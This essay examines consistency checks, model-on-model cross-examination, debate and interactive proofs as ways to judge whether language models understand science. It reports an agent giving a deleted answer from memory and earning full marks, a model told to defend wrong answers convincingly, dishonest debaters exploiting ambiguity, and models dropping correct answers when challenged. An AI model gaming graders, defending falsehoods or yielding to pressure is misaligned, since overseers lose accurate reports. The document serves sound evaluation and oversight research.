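# Cross-examination and consistency checks as evidence of scientific understanding in language models

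## What the tests are and what a pass can show

Consistency checks and cross-examination are ways to test a language model, a program that answers questions in ordinary text, when nobody can compare its answers with the ground truth (the correct answers, whether or not anyone knows them). A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions are related to each other as the correct answers must be. In cross-examination, an examiner asks a series of questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, to try to bring out contradictions. The examiner may be a person or a second model. The model that answers is called the examinee.

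An example from astrophysics shows why such tests are needed. Some stars pass so close to a massive black hole that its gravity tears them apart, and some of these events give off visible and ultraviolet light. Suppose an astronomer asks a model why. The model replies that gas from the star forms a bubble around the remains, and that the bubble's surface is at the right temperature to glow at those wavelengths. This is a real explanation, which *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) takes from a 2024 simulation by Price and co-workers. They used general relativity to work out how the gas moves, and made assumptions about the star's structure and how the gas produces light. Few readers could repeat that work, and a wrong answer in the same confident tone would look much the same to them.

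They could still ask the model follow-up questions, such as why the light is visible rather than X-rays and what observation would count against the bubble explanation. They could also reword the original question in a fresh conversation and see whether the model still proposes the bubble. This is a paraphrase check, in which the answer should stay the same because the question's meaning hasn't changed. Or they could compare related answers, for instance by asking how the light would change if the surface of the bubble were hotter. School physics is enough to predict the right answer without a simulation, because an ideal glowing body gives off light of shorter wavelengths as it heats up. This is an altered-premise check, in which a condition in the question is changed and the answer should change in a known way.

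### Scientific understanding as an ability

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt developed the most widely used account of what such questions might test. On his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the observations, does not contradict itself and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to particular scientists if it has qualities that help them use it, given their skills and background. Because this could sound like a matter of taste, de Regt adds a test. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences in outline "without performing exact calculations". In the case of the torn star, someone who passes the test knows which way the light would shift before running a calculation or simulation. De Regt and colleagues regard the test as sufficient but not necessary, and as suited mainly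 to physics and related fields, where theories are quantitative. They also note that in astrophysics, scientists must see how a simulation's assumptions shaped its output, even if the simulation reproduces the signal.

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which De Regt co-wrote, turns this account into something an examiner could score. It treats understanding as a matter of degree and measures it by three abilities. What-questions test whether the examinee has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon (what is the charge of the electron?). Why-questions test whether it can produce explanations that are consistent and fit the evidence (why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate?). What-if questions test whether it can infer correctly how things would differ under other conditions. For a weight oscillating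 on a spring, an examiner might ask what happens to the period if the spring is stiffer, or, going outside the usual model, what happens if the spring breaks.

Barman and colleagues expect anyone who can answer what-if questions to be able to answer why-questions too, but not the reverse. They keep the easier levels because a test made only of what-if questions would give a zero to every examinee that fails it. They also advise examiners to use unusual contrasts ("why A rather than B?"), since a model is less likely to have memorised the answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026), a later benchmark, tests the what-if ability with 220 open questions. Such questions may have several defensible outcomes, so the benchmark's designers want graders to judge the causal explanation in each answer rather than the outcome alone.

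These accounts give a working definition of scientific understanding as the ability to explain a phenomenon, apply the theory to new cases and say what would change if conditions changed. Knowing the facts is necessary for this but not sufficient.

The definition deliberately leaves out consciousness. Barman and colleagues argue that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and that teachers judge students by their answers and exercises without inspecting the mechanisms in their heads. Not every philosopher agrees, and Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), describe a view on which conscious imagination deepens understanding. Someone who already accepts that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may grasp this more deeply after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Questioning cannot settle this dispute, because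 a conscious and an unconscious examinee that gave the same answers would get the same result.

### Correct answers without understanding

Chen and colleagues also illustrate how a system can give correct answers without understanding. They compare two hypothetical systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the time in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's laws to calculate the distance as half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time. It ignores air friction and gets 76%. The table scores higher, but only the equation can predict the distance for times that are not in the table.

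Whether the table "understands" anything depends partly on how test performance relates to understanding. On one view, performance is at least part of what understanding is; on another, it is only evidence of something inside the system. This difference matters less to an examiner than it seems to, because even if understanding is only an ability, a test samples that ability at a few points and the examiner has to infer the rest.

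Real models show the same gap. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested AI agents, models that write and run their own analyses, on 18 biology questions that come with data on gene activity in single cells. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. Zhang and Li then edited the data files to remove the evidence for the original answer or make it point to a different one. They gave credit only when an agent was right at first, changed or flagged its answer when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By that standard, the agents' accuracy was 41%.

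In one run, Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting the answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing, gave it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks. The agent clearly knew some biology, but the mark was supposed to certify an analysis of the data, and the answer did not come from one. On ten tasks with reversed evidence, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore often read the data, but what they remembered seems to have interfered.

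Zhang and Li also give a short proof that is relevant to every test of this kind. For any run that ends in a correct answer, two agents could behave identically in that run but differently once the evidence changes. A grader who sees only the original run must give both the same mark, so telling them apart requires asking a related question.

### The form of a check

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the logic of related questions in a general form. If questions x₁, …, xₙ stand in some relation P, then the correct answers to them must stand in some relation Q. Writing f(x) for the model's answer to question x, the model is consistent on this check if

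P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

for every set of questions. The examiner must be able to tell whether P and Q hold, but need not know a single correct answer. One of their examples is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament without doing so. If it says 40%, something is wrong with its forecasts, and one can know that before a ball is kicked.

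The checks on the torn star have the same form. In a paraphrase check, P is "these two questions mean the same" and Q is "the answers agree". In the altered-premise check, P is "the second question is the same as the first except that the surface is hotter" and Q is "the light in the second answer has shorter wavelengths".

A violation is a set of answers that breaks a check. A single violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, because Q would hold if they were all correct. It does not show which answer is wrong. If a model describes the bubble of gas in one conversation and in the next denies that any bubble forms, one of the two replies is false, but the examiner cannot tell which from the contradiction alone, and it may well be the one the examiner found more convincing.

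The proof also depends on the step from P to Q being sound. A careless rewording can change what a question means, and then the apparent violation is the examiner's mistake. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues work mainly with rules that hold without exception, and accept finding fewer errors so that the ones they find are real. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Averaging over several answers reduces this problem, though Fluri and colleagues would not trust a model with high-stakes decisions if randomness alone often made it contradict itself.

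A pass does not prove understanding by itself, because false answers can be as consistent with one another as true ones. A model could place the source of the light in the wrong part of the wreck and still answer every question about temperature and wavelength correctly. Philosophers recognize the same problem in the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that for every coherent system of beliefs, one can conceive of others that are just as coherent and contradict it. Barman and colleagues find the same flaw in an earlier test of machine understanding, which Krenn and co-workers proposed in 2022. In that test, a model teaches a theory to a student and passes if a referee cannot tell the quality of the model's explanations from that of the student's,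 so it also passes if both are equally wrong.

### What a pass is worth

A pass can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives its weight. The figures that follow are illustrative. An examiner thinks it as likely as not that a model understands some phenomenon. Of the models that understand it, 95% would pass a certain check; of those that do not, 20% would pass anyway. The probability that a model which passes understands the phenomenon is then

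(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83.

Suppose 100 models understand the subject and 100 do not. If 95 of the first group and 20 of the second pass, then 115 models pass, and about 83% of those understand the subject. A pass therefore raises the examiner's probability that a model understands from 50% to about 83%. A failure changes the probability more, lowering it to about 6%, because 5 models that understand fail along with 80 that do not. It does not fall to zero because the violation proves that an answer was wrong, and a model that understands a subject can still get an answer wrong.

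Almost everything depends on the 20%. With the other figures fixed, the result changes as follows.

| Models without understanding that pass | Probability of understanding after a pass |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 90% | 51% |

In the bottom row, the examiner has learned almost nothing, however impressive the transcript is. The result also depends on the examiner's starting estimate, and one who began at 10% would reach only about 35% with the original figures.

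Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, built a theory of evidence around a similar idea. According to the summary in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one. For a consistency check, the flaw is a lack of understanding, so how much a pass shows depends on how often the check would catch it.

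The answer may be "not often enough". *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that school exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, which a handful of questions can rule out. Models may misunderstand it in ways no person would, and the models in the study often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. A model may also pass because it holds a false belief consistently, or because its developers trained it on the same kind of check. The 95% is open to doubt too, since some models give up a correct answer merely because the questioner objects.

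Passing more checks adds evidence, but how much depends on whether the checks are independent. If two checks were independent, each with the figures above, passing both would raise the probability to about 96%, but independence is a demanding condition. In the classic example that Olsson discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several unreliable witnesses tell the same story, and their agreement makes it credible because they did not influence one another. Putting ten rewordings to one model is closer to hearing one witness ten times. Suppose that 90% of the models without understanding that passed the first check also pass the second, while the models with understanding still pass at 95%. The second pass then adds less than one percentage point. Olsson also proves that if independent witnesses are worthless individually, their agreement is worthless too. Likewise, if models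 pass a check equally often with and without understanding, repeating it independently adds no evidence.

A pass also doesn't show exactly what the model has understood. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the same correct answers fit many descriptions of an ability, and that these descriptions predict different answers only to questions nobody has asked yet. A model that passes the altered-premise check on the bubble may understand how black holes tear stars apart, or it may equally know how hot bodies glow and nothing about black holes. Twenty more questions about temperature would not separate these possibilities, but one about how the gas leaves the star might.

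An examiner would have to estimate the share of false passes on questions with known answers, then assume that the share is the same on questions without known answers. Reynolds would want separate evidence for that assumption, and rightly, because a model relies less on memory for unfamiliar questions and has to work out more of the answer. Barman and colleagues suggest a slower way to get such evidence, in which scientists write what-if questions that nobody can answer yet, collect the models' replies, and score them once research has settled the answers.

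## One model questioning another about its claims

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first full protocol for cross-examining a language model. The idea comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer tries to lead a witness into a contradiction. In the protocol, a second model takes the lawyer's role, and many questions with known answers make it possible to measure how often false claims survive questioning.

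An examination begins with one claim by the examinee and has three stages. In the setup, the researchers describe the task to the examiner, show it the claim and ask it for questions to pass on to the examinee. In the follow-up stage, the examiner reads the answers and can ask more questions, for up to five turns. In the last stage, it judges the claim "correct" or "incorrect". Between 9% and 15% of examinations ended without a clear verdict, and the researchers counted those claims as rejected. Neither model needs extra training, and one model can play both parts under different instructions.

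In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has anything to do with marriage and whether any other gods do. The examinee answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the claim. The contradiction came mostly from the first question, which only restated the claim as a question. The examiner then had to choose between Hymenaeus and Hera by comparing the contradictory answers with each other and, presumably, with its own knowledge of mythology.

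Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. The examiner reworded the claim as a question in about 60% of them and rephrased one of its own questions in about half. Examiners also asked about what a claim implied. For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, the examiner asked whether he was known for directing any films. Such questions appeared in 70% of the examinations in which GPT-3 correctly caught a false claim, and in 87.5% of those in which ChatGPT did. Examiners sometimes split a claim into smaller questions. For a claim about the second-oldest child in a C. S. Lewis novel, the examiner asked for the children's birth order, then their ages, then who came second. ChatGPT split claims in about 75% of cases and GPT-3 in only 10%. The examiner asked for evidence in about 30% of cases, which is probably the least useful tactic, since a model can invent a source as easily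 as a fact.

### How many false claims the examiners caught

The claims came from about 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets: trivia (TriviaQA), questions from real users (Natural Questions), and two sets about simple facts on people, places and works (LAMA and PopQA). GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examined themselves, and ChatGPT also examined LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from Meta. In the best version, each claim was examined three times and rejected if it failed at least twice. The examiners caught 71% to 84% of the false claims, and 79% to 88% of the claims they rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 18% to 36% of its false claims. When ChatGPT said it was unsure, it was wrong about as often as when an examination rejected its claim, but cross-examination found far more of the errors.

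Claims that passed questioning were also more likely to be true. On PopQA, 46% of ChatGPT's claims were true before questioning, and the published figures imply that about 82% of those that passed were true. On LAMA, the same calculation gives a rise from 81% to about 94%.

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are now of historical interest, but the design has weaknesses that newer models don't remove. The examinee never has to explain anything or predict what would happen under other conditions, so the protocol tests whether a model recalls a fact reliably, which is only a small part of scientific understanding. ChatGPT was also far more accurate than LLaMA when it served as LLaMA's examiner. On PopQA, 46% of ChatGPT's own claims were true, compared with 25% of LLaMA's. ChatGPT may have rejected some of LLaMA's claims because it had the right answer, not because it found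 a contradiction, and it would lose that advantage on a question nobody can answer.

Cross-examination differs from a fixed questionnaire because it includes follow-up questions, but their benefit is less clear than it first appears. Cohen and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were right. They report that GPT-3's score on Natural Questions fell from 78 to 68 without follow-up questions, but the version that scored 78 also used three examinations and a vote. A single examination scored 68.5 with follow-up questions and 68.3 without them. Across the question sets, follow-up questions added between 0.2 and 3.9 points to a single examination of GPT-3 or LLaMA. Most of the reported gain may have come from holding three examinations and voting.

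### Examinations on scientific questions

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) applies a similar examination to much harder material, the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond. These cover biology, physics and chemistry, and non-experts find them difficult even with web access. The examinee chooses an answer and supports it with three to five smaller claims that the examiner can check separately. The examiner then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the claim it finds weakest, for up to 12 turns. An answer passes only if the examiner accepts it and the examinee has never changed it. This rule is blunt, because a challenge can also make a model abandon a right answer, but it excludes answers that changed under questioning.

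In a follow-up, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) counted passes separately for examinees that were right at first and examinees that were wrong, which gives the figures needed to apply Bayes' rule. The figures include results on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. The last column of the table below shows the share of right answers that passed divided by the share of wrong answers that passed. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio. The ratio would be 4.75 for the illustrative check in the previous section, which 95% of models with understanding passed and 20% of the others passed.

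| Examinee / examiner | Questions | Wrong answers that passed | Right answers that passed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 2.0 |
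| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 0.8 |

On GPQA Diamond, the examiners rejected 85% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 96% of GPT-5.4's, a better rate than in 2023 and on far harder questions. They also rejected many more right answers, a third of Sonnet's and almost half of GPT-5.4's, whereas Cohen and colleagues' figures imply that ChatGPT wrongly rejected only 3% to 15% of its true claims. A failure was therefore weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Sonnet's first answers were right 76% of the time overall, 94% of the time when they passed and 56% of the time when they failed.

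The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because Sedoc and colleagues report less favourable results for the same two Claude models on the same questions, with 84% of the passed answers right. They also compared the protocol with a much simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times. Sonnet gave the same answer every time on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Haiku's best examination, which required at least one challenge before it accepted an answer, passed 65% of the questions, and 90% of those answers were right. Cross-examination used fewer calls to the models, but it didn't clearly perform better than repetition.

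The two methods caught different mistakes. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer eight times on 12 questions, and the examination with the compulsory challenge rejected eight of those 12 answers. It also rejected 27 right answers that had passed the repetition test. Answers that passed both tests were right 96% of the time.

The bottom row of the table, Humanity's Last Exam, matters most for questioning a model about unsolved problems. Haiku passed wrong answers on this exam slightly more often than right ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but even if it is, Haiku's acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognized and accepted those it could not assess at all. Stronger models did better on the same questions, though the benefit varied by field. With GPT-5.5 as examinee and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examiner,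 78% of the passed chemistry answers were right, against 29% of the rest. In physics, only a third of the passed answers were right, against 19% of the rest.

Sedoc and colleagues describe this breakdown as a warning sign that requires no ground truth. That seems wrong, because an examiner that passes both good and bad answers produces transcripts that look like any others. One can discover the problem only by comparing the examiner's verdicts with the correct answers, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

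However, an examiner can be useful without knowing the answer. On the GPQA chemistry questions, GPT-5.4-mini passed only 16% of GPT-5.4's answers, and all the answers it passed were right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that chemistry problems often involve long derivations, so an examiner that can't solve the problem can still ask how one step follows from the last and catch a wrong sign. The examiner's verdict made less difference in physics, where they think errors more often come from a false assumption. Their explanation is plausible, but 16% of the chemistry answers is only about 15 answers.

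Deliberate falsehoods were easier to catch than honest mistakes. Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet the correct answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku stopped 94% of these defences, and 91% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and should keep its defence convincing. Haiku had stopped 85% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, but there were only 47 of them. Cohen and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that ChatGPT rejected 84% to 98% of the false claims it had produced on request, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica. A model that makes a false claim on request may well have learned the correct answer, and its other answers can contradict the claim. An honest mistake is more likely to be consistent with the model's other answers.

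Writing good questions is also a separate skill from answering them. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models tested one another over 3,600 rounds in six fields, including natural science. The questioner saw how its opponent had done in earlier rounds, then wrote a new question with a reference answer and a way to verify it. Three other models acted as judges and had to approve the question before the opponent saw it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91% of its opponents' questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote, often because its working contradicted its own reference answer. A contradiction that appears during cross-examination can therefore be the questioner's mistake.

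*LivingArena* also shows that a model's failure on a question was a sign of a lasting weakness in that field. A model that had failed in a field before failed 31% of the same questioner's new questions in it, compared with 7% if it had not failed there before. When the new questions came from a different questioner, the rates were 18% and 4%. But this design relies on reference answers, which the judges would have difficulty approving for questions beyond their own ability.

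*Autolearn* (2026) offers questions better suited to scientific explanations than the ones examiners wrote for trivia. After reading a passage, a model confirms the background facts, tests each causal step separately, and then asks what else would follow if the passage were true and whether that conflicts with anything known. For the star torn apart by a black hole, it would ask whether the gas really forms a bubble, whether the surface of such a bubble would have the right temperature, and what else astronomers should then see. However, the same model writes the questions and the answers in a single pass, so nothing prevents it from choosing questions that won't expose flaws in its answers.

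### What the examinee remembers

In *LM vs LM*, the examinee sees its earlier answers each time it answers a new question. Suppose it has answered that the surface of the bubble is cool, and the examiner then asks what kind of light the bubble gives off. The examinee can work out an answer that fits its first one, even if it would have answered quite differently in a fresh conversation. The lack of a contradiction then shows that the model can stay consistent with its earlier answers, which language models do well. A contradiction is more informative, because the model could see the answer it was contradicting.

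If the examiner puts the second question to a fresh copy of the model, the copy can't adjust its answer to match the first one. Any agreement must then come from something the copies share, such as knowledge of the subject or the same mistake. However, this method produces more false alarms. Two copies may disagree by chance, or because a question that was clear in the original conversation ("how hot is the surface?") is ambiguous without it.

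In the later protocol, by Sedoc and colleagues, the examiner cannot see the examinee's private reasoning, but the examinee sees its whole defence, so its answers are not independent of one another. Sedoc and colleagues also had Sonnet play both roles in a single reply. It accepted every answer it gave unless the instructions required at least one challenge. With that requirement, the answers it passed were right 14 percentage points more often than the rest, compared with 29 points when Haiku was the examiner.

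### Questioning a copy of one's opponent

The idea of questioning separate copies goes back to work on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems in which two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, tested debate at OpenAI with people playing the models. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

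The dishonest debaters often got away with ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the total displacement increased, and it doesn't. If the honest debater attacked either step of the argument, the dishonest one could claim to have meant whichever sense made that step hold. Judges had trouble following an explanation of the trick in the 250 characters the rules allowed.

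Barnes and colleagues therefore let each debater question a copy of the opponent taken right after the opponent made a claim. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it can't tell which meaning will help its side. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy answers no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

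People cannot be copied, so the group had to approximate the rule, for example by replaying the debate from an earlier point. They found that the method seemed to help, but they gave no success rates. They aimed for judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

They also listed problems that copies don't solve. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long that neither side can find the flaw in it, which leaves no particular claim to question. A debater may also refuse to give a definite answer. A third problem is a rule that lets debaters ask the copies a question about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge. If a model's answers vary at random, ten attempts could produce a mistake from the honest side too.

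Language models are easy to copy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that one can run several copies of a model, or remove the earlier messages of the debate before asking the question. It also proves that with this kind of cross-examination, debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (roughly, without the work growing exponentially with the size of the problem). The judge's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps in the computation, so making the computation a thousand times longer adds only a fixed amount of work.

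### Provers who cannot communicate

The theory behind separate questioning comes from computer science. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, some chosen at random, and must almost always accept true claims and reject false ones, however the prover behaves. With one prover, this works for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) showed in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that with two provers who cannot communicate, it works for the class NEXP, which includes claims whose shortest known proofs are exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. Barnes and colleagues report the same increase, from PSPACE to NEXP, when they add cross-examination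 to debate.

The second prover helps because a single prover can remember every earlier question and choose each new answer to fit. The answers in a book are fixed before the verifier opens it. Babai and colleagues explain how two provers can stand in for a book. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the second. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its answer, like a book's, can depend only on that question. If the first prover has changed even one answer to suit the conversation, the verifier has some chance of picking that question and seeing the difference.

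With ten questions, the chance of catching a single changed answer is at least one in ten, so a cheat survives a round with a probability of at most 90%. Over 100 rounds this falls to

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, and the result still holds. All they can agree on is what to write in the book.

But the book itself may be false, and a long proof can contain a single wrong line that the verifier is unlikely to look up. Zhang and colleagues discuss an everyday version in which a conference organizer checks a schedule by testing requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each random test has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict. It takes 59 tests to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, so the organizer would do better to read the whole schedule.

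Babai and colleagues avoid this problem by translating the claim from logic into arithmetic, so that "A and B" becomes A times B and "not A" becomes 1 minus A. An honest book then contains the values of a polynomial, an expression such as x³ + 2x, which spreads any error widely. Two different polynomials of degree 3 in one variable agree at no more than three points, so if the verifier compares them at a point picked at random from 1,000, it finds a difference with a probability of at least 99.7%. A further test checks that the book contains something close to such a polynomial. If the claim is false, any book has at most a tiny probability of passing all these tests.

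An explanation in ordinary scientific prose has no such encoding. Copies of a language model resemble provers who agreed on a strategy in advance, since they come from the same training. This does no harm in the mathematical setting, because a false claim there has no consistent set of answers. A false claim in prose often has one, and every copy can give those answers without any communication. An error in prose also does not spread. A mistaken assumption about the structure of the torn star might change one number in the explanation and leave every other sentence as it was. Even deciding whether two answers agree takes judgment, as the iceberg example shows, while a verifier in an interactive proof only has to compare numbers.

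In Zhang and colleagues' theory, passing a check counts as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing an error, no matter how the model answers. Nobody knows this chance for a question such as whether Ben Affleck has directed any films. *LM vs LM* and its successors provide weaker evidence, an average over past questions.

Some parts of science are closer to the mathematical setting. A simulation of the torn star is a computation, so a verifier could in principle use an interactive proof to check that the program produces the light that the model reports. The proof would not show that the program's assumptions about the star are true. To check those, the astronomer would still have to rely on questions in ordinary language and on observations.

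## Rewording a question and changing its premises

A model can pass every paraphrase check on a question and still fail an altered-premise check by giving the same answer after a condition changes.

### Heating a gas

Take a gas in a rigid sealed container and double its absolute temperature, which scientists measure in kelvins from absolute zero. The ideal gas law, a good approximation for most gases at ordinary pressures, is

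pV = nRT,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. The container fixes V and the seal fixes n, so p must double when T does. The examiner can ask about a steel cylinder that goes from 300 to 600 kelvins, or ask by what factor the pressure rises when the gas becomes twice as hot in kelvins. The answer is the same.

If a freely moving piston replaces the lid and the outside pressure is constant, the piston moves outwards until the pressure inside matches the pressure outside, so p stays the same and V doubles. A model that always answers "doubles" when asked about the pressure would get the piston question wrong, even though it answers every rewording of the original question correctly.

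| Absolute temperature doubles, and... | Pressure | A model that always says "doubles" |
|---|---|---|
| the container is rigid and sealed | doubles | right |
| the same, in other words | doubles | right |
| a piston moves freely against constant outside pressure | stays the same | wrong |
| half the gas escapes from a rigid container | stays the same | wrong |
| someone squeezes the sealed gas into half the volume | quadruples | wrong |

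A model could memorise the piston case too, so the table has two further changes. Each new premise with a different answer leaves fewer ways to pass without using the law. Nearly every model that has only memorised "doubles" would pass the paraphrases, but far fewer would get all five rows right.

However, altering a premise usefully takes more knowledge than paraphrasing a question. Besides understanding the question, which is enough to paraphrase it, the examiner has to know how the answer should change. For a research question, that may be nearly as hard as finding the answer.

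### Consistency and accuracy

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran an early large paraphrase check in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on", and had models fill in the missing word. BERT-large, an early Google model, gave matching answers to 61% of pairs of rewordings and was right 48% of the time. A trivial program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, much like the model that always says "doubles", was 100% consistent and 23% accurate.

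In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) concluded that consistency and accuracy "do not appear to be correlated". They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that people often answer with a popular misconception. Meta's larger OPT models tended to be more consistent but, up to a certain size, less truthful.

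Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine models on six sets of questions, from judging film reviews to the graduate-level science of GPQA. They asked each question in 24 variants, varying the wording, the examples in the prompt, stray characters and the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses its words), and counted a question as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, all 24 answers agreed for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If errors had occurred independently in each variant, the figure would have been 33% to 54%. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) had already found that accuracy and consistency rose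 together when RoBERTa models, which are older, were trained on more text.

These results are compatible. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared easy tasks with hard ones, and a model that has mastered a task gives the right answer however the question is worded. Raj and colleagues compared models on questions that share a tempting wrong answer, and a model that has learned a misconception can repeat it in any wording. Consistency is therefore a reasonable guide to accuracy when a model's errors vary, but a poor one when it keeps making the same error. An examiner asking an unsolved question doesn't know which case applies. The 92.4% also describes averages over whole sets of questions, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular consistent answer is right.

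### Right answers that fail a rewording

A model's correct answer may depend on how the question is worded. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions so that the meaning stayed the same but other models got them wrong. They then tested eight models, counting only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. The ranges below cover the question sets SimpleQuestions, PopQA and TruthfulQA.

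| Examinee | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6–10% | 15–26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40–46% | 51–61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37–46% | 74–86% |

Ordinary rewordings would probably cause fewer wrong answers, because the instructions to the rewriting model suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. These instructions seem to matter more than the rewriter's special training. When DeepSeek-V3 followed them with no extra training, a single rewording made Qwen2.5-7B give a wrong answer 51% of the time on TruthfulQA, compared with 46% for the trained rewriter.

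Such a failure may mean that the model has learned the fact but fails to produce it when the question is tangled, or that its original answer was partly luck. Luck is a serious possibility for the weaker models, since Qwen2.5-7B originally got only 23% of SimpleQuestions right. Either way, the original answer was weaker evidence of knowledge than it seemed. As in *LM vs LM*, though, the questions ask for single facts, not explanations.

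### Changed meanings and random answers

Sometimes the rewording changes the question. If an examiner drops the word "absolute" from the gas question, a model may reasonably take "the temperature doubles" to mean a rise from 27°C to 54°C. That is a rise from 300 to 327 kelvins, which increases the pressure by only 9%.

To check that a rewording keeps the original meaning, researchers usually have people compare the two wordings. Elazar and colleagues did this with graduate students, who agreed that the patterns were paraphrases 95.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge each rewording and counted failures only on those it accepted. They also had at least three graduate students judge each of 500 rewordings of TruthfulQA questions. With one rewording per question, the students accepted 83% and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of a larger sample, a difference that could be chance. But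 if a few rewordings in every hundred changed the meaning and DeepSeek-V3 accepted them anyway, they could account for much of GPT-5's 6% failure rate on TruthfulQA, though not for failure rates of 40%.

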